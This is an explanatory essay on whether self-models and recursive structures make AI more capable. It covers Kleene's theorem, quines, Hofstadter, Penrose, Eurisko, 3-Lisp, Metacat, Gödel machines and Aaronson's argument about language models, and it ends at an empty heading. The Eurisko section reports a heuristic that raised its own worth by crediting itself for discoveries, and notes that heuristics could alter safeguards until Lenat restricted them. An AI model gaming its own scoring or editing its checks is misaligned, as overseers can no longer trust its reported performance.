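# Whether self-models and recursive structure make AI systems more capable

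## What counts as self-reference in software?

Software is self-referential when it describes, inspects or changes its own code, states or output. The idea is about as old as the theory of computation. In the 1930s, logicians used sentences that refer to themselves, and then machines that compute on their own descriptions, to find the limits of proof and computation. Some later researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expected self-reference to be an ingredient of intelligence. The best-known version of this view is based on "strange loops", Douglas Hofstadter's term for paths through the levels of a hierarchy that lead back to where they began.

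Researchers now disagree about whether self-reference makes AI systems more capable. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues that language models became broadly competent even though nobody built self-reference into them. Other research groups report gains from robots that model their own bodies, from neural networks that run the same layers several times, and from agents that rewrite their own code. These findings may not conflict, because "self-reference" covers at least five different structures, and in some of them the system has no representation of itself.

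### How a language model produces text

Much of the dispute concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models generate text by predicting the next token. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines a token as a unit of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, numerical values that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one number inside the network influences another.

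Training sets these values. A training program runs the model on very large amounts of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use after training.

A layer is one stage of the model's calculation. Software first turns each token into a list of numbers. The layer updates every list, mixing in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and passes the results to the next layer. GPT-J, a small model from 2021, has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

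### Five structures

One question helps to tell the structures apart: would the calculation be any different if the material came from somewhere else?

The most common kind is output fed back as input. A language model that has just produced "The capital of France is" receives those words as input when it computes the next one, "Paris". In this process, called autoregression, the model produces text one token at a time, choosing each based on all earlier tokens, including its own. This is repetition, since the layers would do the same arithmetic if a person had typed the same words. Aaronson leaves autoregression out of his argument as "just dynamical feedback". That description fits any process whose output returns as input without a representation of the process, such as a loudspeaker that howls because a microphone picks up its sound.

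A network can also run the same layers repeatedly. A looped model with ten layers might send its numbers through all ten four times before it answers, so the text gets forty layers of processing from ten layers' worth of weights. This is also repetition. The numbers encode the text, and nothing in the design requires them to encode the network. Such models are often called "recursive", which can cause confusion. In programming, a recursive function is one that calls itself. For example, a function can compute the factorial of 5 by calling itself on 4 and multiplying the result by 5. It calls itself by name, without examining its own code.

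Self-review is harder to classify. Suppose a model writes a proof and then, when asked to look for mistakes in it, writes a corrected version. The model is inspecting its own output, so this is self-reference in the broad sense, but it represents the proof and not the system that wrote it. It could review a stranger's proof the same way. Alexis Hunt, commenting under Aaronson's post, suggested that this could be called a kind of strange loop, though it could also be called proofreading.

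A self-model is a representation, inside a system, of that system's own body, states or abilities, so it matters which system the material comes from. A walking robot might use a simulation of its own legs to predict where a motor command will take it; a simulation of another robot's legs would give it wrong predictions. A language model that estimates its chance of answering a question correctly might also have a self-model, provided the estimate draws on facts about that particular model and not only on how hard people find such questions.

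Some programs edit their own code. For example, a coding agent can open the file that holds its instructions, change how it searches for bugs, and restart from the new version. Such an agent usually edits its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. It represents itself at least as text, but it need not represent what the text does, because a program can also change itself by trying random edits and keeping those that work. *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* traces self-modification to a tradition of its own, with the intuition that a system should sometimes become something other than it was. Self-reference doesn't require self-modification, since a program can print its own code without changing it.

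Training does not usually count as self-modification, because a separate program adjusts the weights. Some agents called "self-improving" do not count either, because a fixed outside program proposes all the edits to them.

These differences limit what any one experiment can show. For example, if looping a model's layers improves its performance, that isn't evidence that self-models help, and a failure of self-review doesn't count against programs that rewrite themselves.

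### How a program obtains its own code

John Case, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, uses a picture to answer an old worry that no machine could contain a complete description of itself. The description would supposedly have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end. The picture appears on his page *Machine Self-Reference* and in his undated lecture slides, *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*.

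A robot with a transparent front stands before a mirror and a writing board. It sees its entire mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal. It can then compute with the copy as it would with any other data on the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, it does not have to contain a further copy, so there is no infinite regress. What the robot does with its self-description depends entirely on how its builder designed it.

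Ordinary programs have no mirror, but they can manage without one. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. In the programming language Python, this one line is enough:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part before the last semicolon stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`, with a gap marked `%r`. The part after it prints the template, filling the gap with a quoted copy of the template itself (the doubled percent sign comes out as a single one). The result is the line above, character for character. Finlayson's *Recursion Theorem* gives an English version, an instruction that reproduces itself when carried out: "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by the same sentence in quotation marks.

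Printing is only one thing that a program can do with its own text. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now known as his recursion theorem or second recursion theorem, in a short note of 1938. The note states and proves it in two lines and without any fanfare, as Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, recounts. In plain words: take any task that a program could perform on a program text together with some other input. Then there is a program that performs that task on its own text together with the input. In Case's notation, for every program p there is a program e such that, for every input x,

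φₑ(x) = φₚ(e, x),

where φₑ is the function that program e computes. Here p stands for the use to which the self-description will go, and e for the program that has the self-description.

*Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) gives a short proof that, for a given task A, there is a program that performs A on its own text. The proof uses a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program with two instructions: "run M on M's own text and call the result r; then perform A on r and the input." When F is given its own text, it outputs a program R whose instructions are: "run F on F's own text and call the result r; then perform A on r and the input." Running F on F's own text is what produced R, so r is the text of R, and R performs A on its own text.

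Fenner notes that the theorem holds for any general-purpose model of computation, and for languages such as C, Java, Python and Lisp. If A is "print the text", R is a quine. If A is "compare the text with the input", R is a program that accepts only its own source code. The construction is also fast. According to Case, in any natural programming system one can construct e from p in time proportional to the length of p, and e then takes time at most proportional to that length plus the running time of p. In practice, programmers rarely need the construction. The rules for quines forbid a program to read its own file from the disk, but an AI agent has no such restriction and can open the file.

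So self-reference in this sense is easy to achieve and does little for a program by itself. One of Fenner's exercises describes a program whose only instruction is to run itself on the same input. The program has full access to its own text but never finishes.

Even a complete copy of a program's code leaves most questions about its behaviour open. Suppose a predictor could always determine correctly whether any given program will accept any given input. One could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on itself, and does the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor exists. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to show that no program can return the shortest equivalent of every program, a limit relevant to self-editing. Both results are about methods that would have to work in every case, so a system could still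 predict itself well enough, or improve itself a good deal, in the cases that matter.

Case separates two levels of self-model. The low-level one is the wiring diagram or program text. Higher-level ones are general descriptions of behaviour, such as his human example, "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time". He regards the low-level model as more basic because a machine with a strong enough mathematical theory may be able to prove higher-level facts from it. That route looks unpromising for a neural network. The low-level self-model of GPT-J is a list of 6 billion numbers, which is far more than a language model can take in at once, even at one token per number, and reading the list would not reveal which questions the model gets wrong. Kleene's theorem guarantees access to the list, but not to the higher-level self-model that a network would probably need in order to benefit.

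### Three claims about capability

Arguments about self-reference and intelligence often run together three claims that call for different evidence:

1. Self-reference is necessary: no system reaches high capability without it.
2. Self-reference is helpful: a system does better with it than without it, at the same cost.
3. Self-reference produces a jump: once a system has it, capability rises suddenly or at an accelerating rate.

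A single highly capable system without self-reference would refute the claim that high capability requires self-reference. Aaronson argues this way against the view that engineers have to build self-reference in. Similarly, in the theory of computation, Case writes that self-reference is "not needed to compute all that is computable", and Kleene's theorem fails in some artificial programming systems that can still compute everything any other system can. This settles the question for computability in principle, where time and memory are unlimited, but not for systems of realistic size.

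Self-reference can be helpful even if it isn't necessary. Case gives two mathematical arguments that it is helpful, one of which is that it allows short programs. For any computable function H, however fast it grows, there is a program that measures its own length, applies H to the result, and accepts exactly the numbers up to that value. The program therefore decides a finite set with more than H(length) members, which it could never have stored as a table. But a programmer could usually get the same effect by replacing the program's own length with a large enough constant, so the example is better evidence that self-reference is convenient than that it adds power.

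Case's other argument treats the refutation of the perfect predictor as a two-move game, in which one player puts forward a predictor and the other replies with a program that defies it. The second player's winning strategy uses self-knowledge, but it also requires knowing the opponent's move, which few real contests reveal. *Machine Self-Reference* also reports a result by Case's student Jim Royer on control structures, which determine how a program's execution proceeds. Neither self-reference nor the if-then-else branch can be built from the other alone, but together they can build every control structure. Self-reference is therefore a real addition to a programmer's tools, but how much it improves the performance of a robot or a language model is an empirical question. Case cites one experiment, on robots that use self-models to compensate for injury.

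A jump is the strongest of the three claims because it requires improvement to speed up. An agent that edits its own code might get better with every round of editing and still show no jump, if each round adds no more than the last. Improvement accelerates only if each change makes the agent better at finding the next one, by enough to outweigh the fact that easy improvements tend to be found first. Of the five structures, only the program that edits its own code has an obvious route to this, because it changes the same system that finds the improvements. Looping layers or reviewing an answer may raise a score, but it leaves the system unchanged for the next problem.

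## Why was self-reference expected to produce intelligence?

Ordinary software handles the situations its programmer foresaw. An intelligent system must also handle unforeseen ones, so it seems to need rules for changing its rules, and perhaps further rules for changing those. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, developed this idea in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Rules that change themselves, directly or indirectly, form what he called strange loops, and he wrote in the book's introduction that such loops are at the core of intelligence.

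### Hofstadter's strange loops

The book's main example is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems for mathematics, such as the one in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Gödel gave a number to every formula and proof in such a system, so that some statements about numbers are also statements about proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that, read as a statement about proofs, means "G has no proof in this system". If the system proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Landsman (2007), reviewing Hofstadter's later book *I Am a Strange Loop*, quotes Hofstadter's definition of a strange loop as a "level-crossing feedback loop". In Gödel's theorem, the loop crosses from numbers to proofs, and the feedback is that the system ends up describing itself.

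Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter suggests that ideas, analogies, consciousness and free will all depend on a strange loop in the brain, in which high-level symbols influence the neurons that produce them. Cass recalls in *Two minds* that most readers took the book as support for artificial intelligence. Hofstadter felt that they had overlooked his main point, and in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) he restated it as a theory of the self. In this theory, a brain's open-ended stock of symbols comes to include one for the brain's owner, and the resulting loop is what a person calls "I". Only the 1979 book's passage about rules bears directly on whether a program with such a loop would solve more problems.

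The theory also leaves open whether self-reference produces intelligence or results from it. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, points out that a system able to represent anything at all can represent itself, while a system that represents itself may be able to do little else. Gödel's sentence G, for example, refers to itself but does nothing. On this view, self-reference follows from a general ability to represent things. Every intelligent creature would then have both, even if only the general ability made it intelligent. Hofstadter's own account fits this reading, since in it an open-ended stock of symbols comes first and makes the self-symbol possible.

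Landsman notes a gap in the analogy between Gödel's system and the brain. Gödel's loop closes because statements at the highest level describe the formal system at the bottom, whereas people who think about themselves think mostly about their thoughts, not their neurons. In Case's terms, Gödel's construction provides a low-level self-model, while a person has a high-level one. Landsman also complains that the 2007 book cites no serious laboratory experiment and doesn't try to show how a brain could sustain the loop.

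### Penrose's opposite conclusion

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose started from the same theorem and concluded that no computer program could match human understanding. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) supposes that some program F contains every method mathematicians use to establish truths. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, Gödel's construction gives a statement G(F) that F cannot prove. But mathematicians who follow the construction can see that G(F) is true. They therefore have a method that F lacks, which contradicts the assumption, and the same reasoning applies to any other program. Penrose inferred that mathematical understanding is not computation, and he looked for its source in physics that no computer can simulate. Self-reference matters as much in this argument as in Hofstadter's, because Penrose held that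 people can go beyond any set of rules by reflecting on those rules.

The standard objection is that mathematicians may not be able to see that G(F) is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency, and mathematicians may be unable to establish it either. A program containing all their methods would be enormously complicated, and they might not recognise it as a description of themselves. Experts have trusted inconsistent systems before. In 1902 Russell told Gottlob Frege of a contradiction in the system on which Frege meant to found arithmetic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. Penrose later replied that mathematicians' errors are correctable slips, so their underlying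 methods are sound. Even if he is right, his argument requires them to *know* that a complete list of their methods is sound, which the reply doesn't establish.

Neither side of this dispute predicts how well a program with a particular form of self-reference would perform, so somebody had to build one to find out.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat came to blame the failure of his program AM (1976) on its inability to change its own rules. AM explored elementary mathematics. It started with concepts such as sets and lists, and with 243 rules of thumb (heuristics) for proposing new concepts, testing them on examples and rating how interesting they were.

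Haase partly rebuilt AM and its successor, and *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how a few heuristics led to AM's best-known results. One heuristic applied whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, and defined the overlap as a new concept. Some of the factorisations that AM had computed were pairs. The heuristic made these a new concept, and the numbers that factor in this way are the primes. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes. The sums covered the even numbers, and AM proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

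Then AM stopped making discoveries. Lenat thought that it needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened, such as number theory, and had no way to produce them. It seemed simple to fix this by treating heuristics as another subject for heuristics to explore. The result was Eurisko, which *EURISKO* (1983) describes in detail.

Eurisko stored everything as a "unit", a record with named slots for properties such as its definition and worth. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could operate on another. In one case, a heuristic recommended generalizing another, which Lenat calls H12, because H12 had often succeeded. A third heuristic did this by changing "and" to "or" in one of H12's conditions. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and generated several heuristics that would have prevented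 the mistake, such as one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It kept that one and a variant of another.

Eurisko's most famous success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into rules for the next designs. One rule favoured values close to an extreme but not quite at it. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge weapons, but Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had exploited, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Johnson (1984) retold the story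 for general readers in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a title that reflects what people hoped for from such programs.

Lenat gives himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40 per cent. He added 146 units about the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet. Over 1,300 hours of computing, he reviewed the output every 12 hours or so, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. Much of Eurisko's part was learning rules about ships, which a program can do without representing itself. These rules seem to have been valuable, since most of the general ones still held in 1982, when many of the best designs had become illegal or useless.

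The closest thing to a comparison with and without self-reference is in mathematics, where Eurisko started from the same set theory as AM. It reproduced many of AM's results. In about 500 hours it examined a thousand further concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. But none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, which is the kind AM had lacked. These results give no sign that self-reference removed AM's limit, though the comparison was not controlled. Lenat and two colleagues had also condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50, and Eurisko used a new representation.

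Lenat also simulated biological evolution, comparing random mutation with mutation controlled by heuristics. He reports almost no progress with random mutation and rapid progress with heuristics, but gives no figures. This is evidence that heuristics help, but not that heuristics that act on heuristics do.

Deeper self-modification went worse. Lenat had represented Eurisko's control loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but the rewrites always introduced bugs. When Eurisko substituted a faster equality test in its own code, this occasionally helped but was usually a mistake. One new heuristic quickly rose to nearly the maximum worth, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could also have altered any safeguard, so he finally blocked their access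 to a small part of it.

Lenat came to attribute both AM's success and Eurisko's difficulties to the way their code was represented. AM's definitions were short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and small edits to them often produced another meaningful concept. For instance, AM could define a set of sets as a set whose every element is a set, and replacing "set" with "list" also gives a sensible definition. Heuristics were long pieces of code, some over a page, and the same kind of edit nearly always made them useless. Edits began to yield good new heuristics only after Lenat had spent years dividing the code among more specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), likewise give representation a "crucial and unique role". If they are right, self-application became productive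 because a person had first designed a language suited to it.

By 1987 Lenat had yet another explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and Edward Feigenbaum argue that a program must know a great deal about the world to perform a complex task well. In *When Will Machines Learn?* Lenat calls the lack of a large store of common-sense knowledge the major bottleneck to automated learning. He stopped working on Eurisko to build such a store, largely by hand, in a project called Cyc.

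Outsiders had trouble judging between these explanations. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, found the program's techniques obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that more than ten years after AM, nobody had rigorously tested any of the explanations. He suspected that the heuristics had hardly mattered. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had found some evidence for this, a set of operators that reached many of AM's concepts, including multiplication and square roots, by brute force.

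Haase identified another human contribution to AM's step from sets to arithmetic. The heuristic behind that step produced lists of identical symbols, and Lenat named them "Numbers". AM used the heuristic only once because it could do nothing with the kind of concept it had created. Haase concluded that a discovery program keeps going only if its outputs can serve as inputs to the same process. A program can meet this requirement for feedback without a self-model.

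### 3-Lisp

Brian Cantwell Smith, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treated self-reference as a problem in language design. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), he aimed for a system that could reason about its own inferences. This work led to 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp in which a program can inspect and alter its own execution.

Lisp programs usually run on an interpreter, another program that reads their instructions and carries them out. In 3-Lisp the interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it needs its own interpreter, which needs another, and so on up an infinite tower. According to the notes to *3-lisp*, a published implementation, a "reflective" function runs one level above the code that calls it. At that level, the caller's expression, its variables and the rest of its computation are ordinary data. A programmer could use such functions to write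 a debugger or add a new control structure to the language. An implementation doesn't have to run infinitely many interpreters. Nearly all of them would be doing routine work, so it can leave out a level until a program needs to run code there.

3-Lisp gives a program access to the current state of its computation as well as its text, while Kleene's theorem supplies only the text. But 3-Lisp doesn't determine what the program should do with this access. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the whole tower without using reflection, which fits the earlier point that self-reference adds nothing to what computers can compute in principle.

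Smith recalls in *Computational Reflections* that Jim des Rivières spent several years implementing and maintaining 3-Lisp. Smith and des Rivières (1984) documented the language in *3-LISP Reference Manual* for a course at Stanford. It never became a common tool for AI, and it mostly influenced other languages. The entry *3-LISP* in HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, lists CLOS, the object system of Common Lisp, among those it influenced. Nobody seems to have compared an AI program in 3-Lisp with the same program in an ordinary Lisp. Such a test would be hard to interpret anyway, because a programmer has to write whatever the reflective functions do.

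### Metacat

Marshall presented Metacat, the program closest to Hofstadter's own ideas, as a doctoral thesis under Hofstadter's supervision (Marshall 1999, *Metacat*). It extends Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves analogies between strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl rather than ijd because they notice that the letters follow one another in the alphabet (Somers 2009, *Metacat*).

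Copycat ran into trouble with xyz because the obvious rule requires a letter after z. It kept no record of its attempts, so it could hit the same obstacle repeatedly. Metacat records the main events of its run, so it can detect a recurring failure, suppress the ideas that led to it, and look for a different interpretation. For example, it might treat xyz as a mirror image of abc and replace x with the letter before it, giving wyz. Metacat also stores its answers, so it can compare two analogies and describe how they differ.

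Marshall says in the abstract of a 2006 paper that this introspective capacity overcame several limitations of the earlier model. Among these early programs, the case that self-reference helped is strongest for Metacat, because a record of another program's failures would not have helped it escape its own. But Marshall and his predecessors specified by hand both its concepts and the kinds of events it should record.

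Copycat is roughly Metacat without the self-watching, but the two also differ in their memory for past problems. As evidence, Marshall's abstract mentions sample runs and examples of the program's commentary. A clearer test would be an ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. The test would switch off Metacat's record of events, leave its memory on, and count the puzzles it solves. A second test could check whether the program does as well with a plain counter, a very small self-model that forces a change of approach after three failures.

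Metacat never moved beyond letter strings, but the work has not entirely stopped. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* offers a version updated in August 2016, and Mitchell's project description *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making*, last updated in May 2023, includes plans to build on both programs.

### The Gödel machine

Eurisko could change itself without any guarantee that the change was an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, proposes a program that rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful.

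Schmidhuber's survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) lists what the machine's initial software contains. There are axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment, including probabilities. There is a goal in the form of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, for example by total future reward. Finally, there is a proof searcher, which works systematically through pairs of a proof and a program. The machine runs a program that rewrites its code once it has a proof that

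E[u | rewrite now] > E[u | keep searching],

where E[u] is expected utility. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, even the proof searcher. As with Kleene's theorem, there is no circularity in the software's containing its own description.

The right-hand side of the inequality explains Schmidhuber's claim that every rewrite is globally optimal. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, continuing to search would have the higher expected utility. The inequality would then be false, and correct axioms would not allow a proof of it.

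The guarantee does not limit how long the first proof will take to find, which makes the design impractical. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Schmidhuber draws on Leonid Levin's search method, which gives a program of n bits a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the available time. If the shortest program able to produce the required proof is 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen letters, the search will take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as that program would need alone. Even if the program needed only a billionth of a second, the search would take some 40 trillion years. The method still counts as "asymptotically optimal" because the term allows any constant factor, however large. The machine could switch to a faster proof searcher, but only after the original one had found a proof that justifies the switch.

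The proof also has to cover everything the altered program might do in future, in an environment that somebody has described correctly in axioms. That is possible for a small mathematical problem but hard to imagine for, say, an agent that repairs other people's software. Some useful rewrites may have no proof. Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* accepts this limit, and adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. But engineers rarely prove that a change is an improvement before they adopt it. They try it and measure the result, and the much later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with such trials.

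No full Gödel machine appears to have improved itself on a practical task, so there are no results to show how much self-reference contributes and how much comes from human knowledge. Schmidhuber does compare the machine in theory with an earlier method by Marcus Hutter, which uses a fixed proof searcher and cannot rewrite itself. The running time of Hutter's method already grows at the optimal rate as problems get larger, but this measure ignores constant slowdowns. Schmidhuber claims that self-reference can reduce those as well, wherever the benefit is provable. A Gödel machine would first have to complete its own initial search, which also has an enormous constant slowdown.

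## Do language models show that self-reference need not be built in?

Neither Eurisko nor Metacat became competent outside a few narrow fields. Language models became broadly competent even though their developers trained them to predict text, not to examine themselves. Aaronson thinks this settles an old question about what machine intelligence requires. Clark (2026) quoted his post at length in *Douglas Hofstadter, LLMs and self-referentiality*, sent to several mailing lists on 1 September 2026.

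### Aaronson's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Current AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge.
2. Nobody needed to build self-reference into any part of these systems, including the neural network, the hardware and the training process.
3. The models can talk about themselves anyway, and this ability "popped out" of the same general training that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

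Aaronson concludes that convincing conversational intelligence does not require explicit self-reference. His third premise addresses an apparent counterexample, which is that models discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people do. This might suggest that someone gave them a special ability to do so.

The most striking support for the first premise comes from recent mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for September, 2026*, lists open problems that AI systems had solved or helped to solve within about a month. The results include a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and an apparent solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The people involved dispute who contributed what to the Navier–Stokes result, and Aaronson doubted that any human had yet read and understood all 166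 pages of the proof.

Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's co-author on Copycat, thinks that researchers often measure machine abilities badly. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes a system that seemed good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers but could also answer the questions without seeing the diagrams. Poor tests like this one weaken broad comparisons with people, but Aaronson's argument can hold even if some scores are inflated. It requires only a system more capable than the older view allowed for a machine with no built-in self-reference, and a flawed test cannot account for a correct proof of an open problem.

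The same successes cast some doubt on the second premise. Alexis Hunt, commenting on Aaronson's post, points out that models can review their own work before they submit it. If developers add such a step to a system that writes proofs, they have built in self-review. Aaronson could answer that self-review requires no self-model. That seems right, but it narrows his conclusion to the claim that nobody had to give the system a representation of itself.

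Aaronson makes two exclusions of his own. One is the system instructions, a self-description that developers place before a conversation to tell the model its name and role. He says that intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on them, which is easy to check by deleting the instructions and giving the model the same mathematics problems. The other, autoregression, is more contentious because a language model cannot write a long answer without it.

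### Self-reference as a by-product

Aaronson compares language models with two earlier inventions. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can express and prove theorems about ZFC. An electronic computer can run a program that takes its own code as input. The inventors did not have to add self-reference separately, because it followed from making the axioms or the instruction set general enough.

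In his account, self-reference mattered more for finding limits than for building things. Its most famous uses in logic and computer science are in proving negative results, such as that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt.

The comparison with computers is loose. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code, but no theorem guarantees that a network trained on text will know anything about itself. Such a network can discuss language models because people have written about them. In Hunt's example, a model slipped a Russian word into a conversation in English and French. When Hunt asked why, it replied that multilingual models are known to do this when the foreign word is very close in meaning to the intended one. The explanation may be correct, but the model could have said the same about another model's slip. The third premise therefore establishes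 only that general training produces talk about language models, not that it produces a self-model.

### Prediction and compression

According to Aaronson, different old ideas proved right: intelligence is about prediction, prediction is about compression, and compression is about finding better upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

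Prediction helps to find short programs because likely tokens need little storage. If a predictor gives the next token probability p, a standard coding method can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. For a text of n tokens this gives, to within a few bits,

K(x) ≤ log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + … + log₂(1/pₙ) + L,

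where L is the length of a program that reproduces the predictor and decodes the text. Training a language model lowers the average of these logarithms on its training text. If L stays the same, better prediction therefore means a shorter description.

Self-reference is used only in the proof that no program can compute K exactly in every case. If a program could, a short program could use it to search for a text whose complexity K is more than a million bits, and print the first one it found. But that short program would itself describe the text in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

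The success of prediction as a training goal isn't evidence against self-models, because the goal doesn't specify how the network should achieve it. A network could develop a self-model during training if that improved its score. The benefit is probably small in the first phase of training, because people wrote most of the text. It could be larger in later phases, when developers train the model on its own attempts at problems and it would benefit from tracking which methods it tends to get wrong.

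### Tried without effect

Another argument against self-reference is that people built self-models and loops into software, and no jump in capability followed. Aaronson doesn't make this argument, and it seems to have no named advocate. Mitchell comes closest when she tells Quanta Magazine that building human psychology into programs did not bring the success that learning from data did, but she is speaking of human psychology in general, not self-reference.

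Aaronson argues against the claim that built-in self-reference is necessary, whereas "tried without effect" is an objection to the claim that it is useful. Even if that objection is correct, it would not show that self-reference is unnecessary, because a system that gains nothing when engineers add a self-model may already have had as much self-reference as it needed.

The argument from failed attempts is weaker than Aaronson's. The attempts were few and poorly controlled, and Metacat's record of its own failures probably helped it with letter puzzles. More importantly, hand-written programs without self-reference did not become broadly intelligent in those decades either. Something else may have held all of them back, such as slow computers or, as Lenat suspected, a lack of common-sense knowledge.

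Neural networks would once have failed the same test. Researchers had studied them since the 1940s, but for most of that time the results gave little hint of what larger networks would do with more data and faster computers. A self-model might likewise become useful only in a system that is already capable. This argument could protect any failed idea indefinitely, unless its supporters agree to judge self-models by whether adding one to a capable system improves that system.

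The objection that self-reference has been tried without effect is stronger against the claim that it produces a jump in capability. Eurisko's heuristics could produce better heuristics, but the program still needed Lenat to keep it going. One stalled program makes such a jump less likely, but does not rule one out for programs that start from a stronger base.

### Loops that nobody designed

Aaronson anticipates the reply that a strange loop might emerge in a language model without anyone designing it. He grants that nothing in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* requires engineers to build one in from the start. He responds by asking whether anyone who had not grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models.

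That is a fair challenge to people who apply the term loosely, but it doesn't show that the loop is absent. Aaronson describes general ability coming first and self-reference second, an order that even fits Hofstadter's theory. Aaronson and Hofstadter differ over whether self-reference does anything important once it appears.

Researchers could test this by finding a model's representation of its own abilities, removing it, and measuring what else the model could no longer do. If performance fell across many tasks, the model's capabilities would depend on self-reference even though nobody had built it in. That result would be consistent with Aaronson's conclusion about *explicit* self-reference, but it would contradict the broader claim that capable systems can do without self-reference. Aaronson doesn't establish the broader claim, because he doesn't show that the models lack self-models.

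In a related objection, Hunt points to training, where developers often use one model to judge another's answers and then adjust the second model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Hunt calls this a limited "external introspection". But the judge assesses the answers, not the system that produced them, and a human could do the same job. Even a model that grades its own answers is only doing self-review. Hunt also accepts Aaronson's main point, that the loops in current systems either emerged or were added by hand and are not necessary in principle.

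### Feedback through the text

*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) gives excerpts from an interview posted that June, in which Hofstadter describes language models as "feed-forward", meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction only. He says he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and that this "just shows that I'm naive".

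Several readers replied that autoregression does put the network inside a loop. One explained that this matters because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps for each token, but it can keep producing tokens, so the total number of steps has no fixed limit.

The readers disagreed about how much information the loop carries. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while each layer passes on thousands of numbers per token. The model can also reuse intermediate results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only results from the layer below it, so the chosen token is the only route from the last layer back to the first. One commenter expected language models to become much more capable once they had loops with more bandwidth. Researchers can test this prediction on looped models.

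So feedback may well be necessary for what language models do, and Aaronson's argument doesn't show otherwise. The dispute is over whether this feedback counts as self-reference. Taken literally, Hofstadter's phrase "level-crossing feedback loop" arguably covers it, because the network's arithmetic produces words and the words then change the arithmetic. But autoregression lacks the self-description in Gödel's construction, since most of the text fed back to the model is about something else. A model could write "I often make sign errors, so I will check line 3" and then act on it, but the self-reference would come from what the sentence says, since the loop would feed back any other sentence in the same way.

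### What Hofstadter claimed

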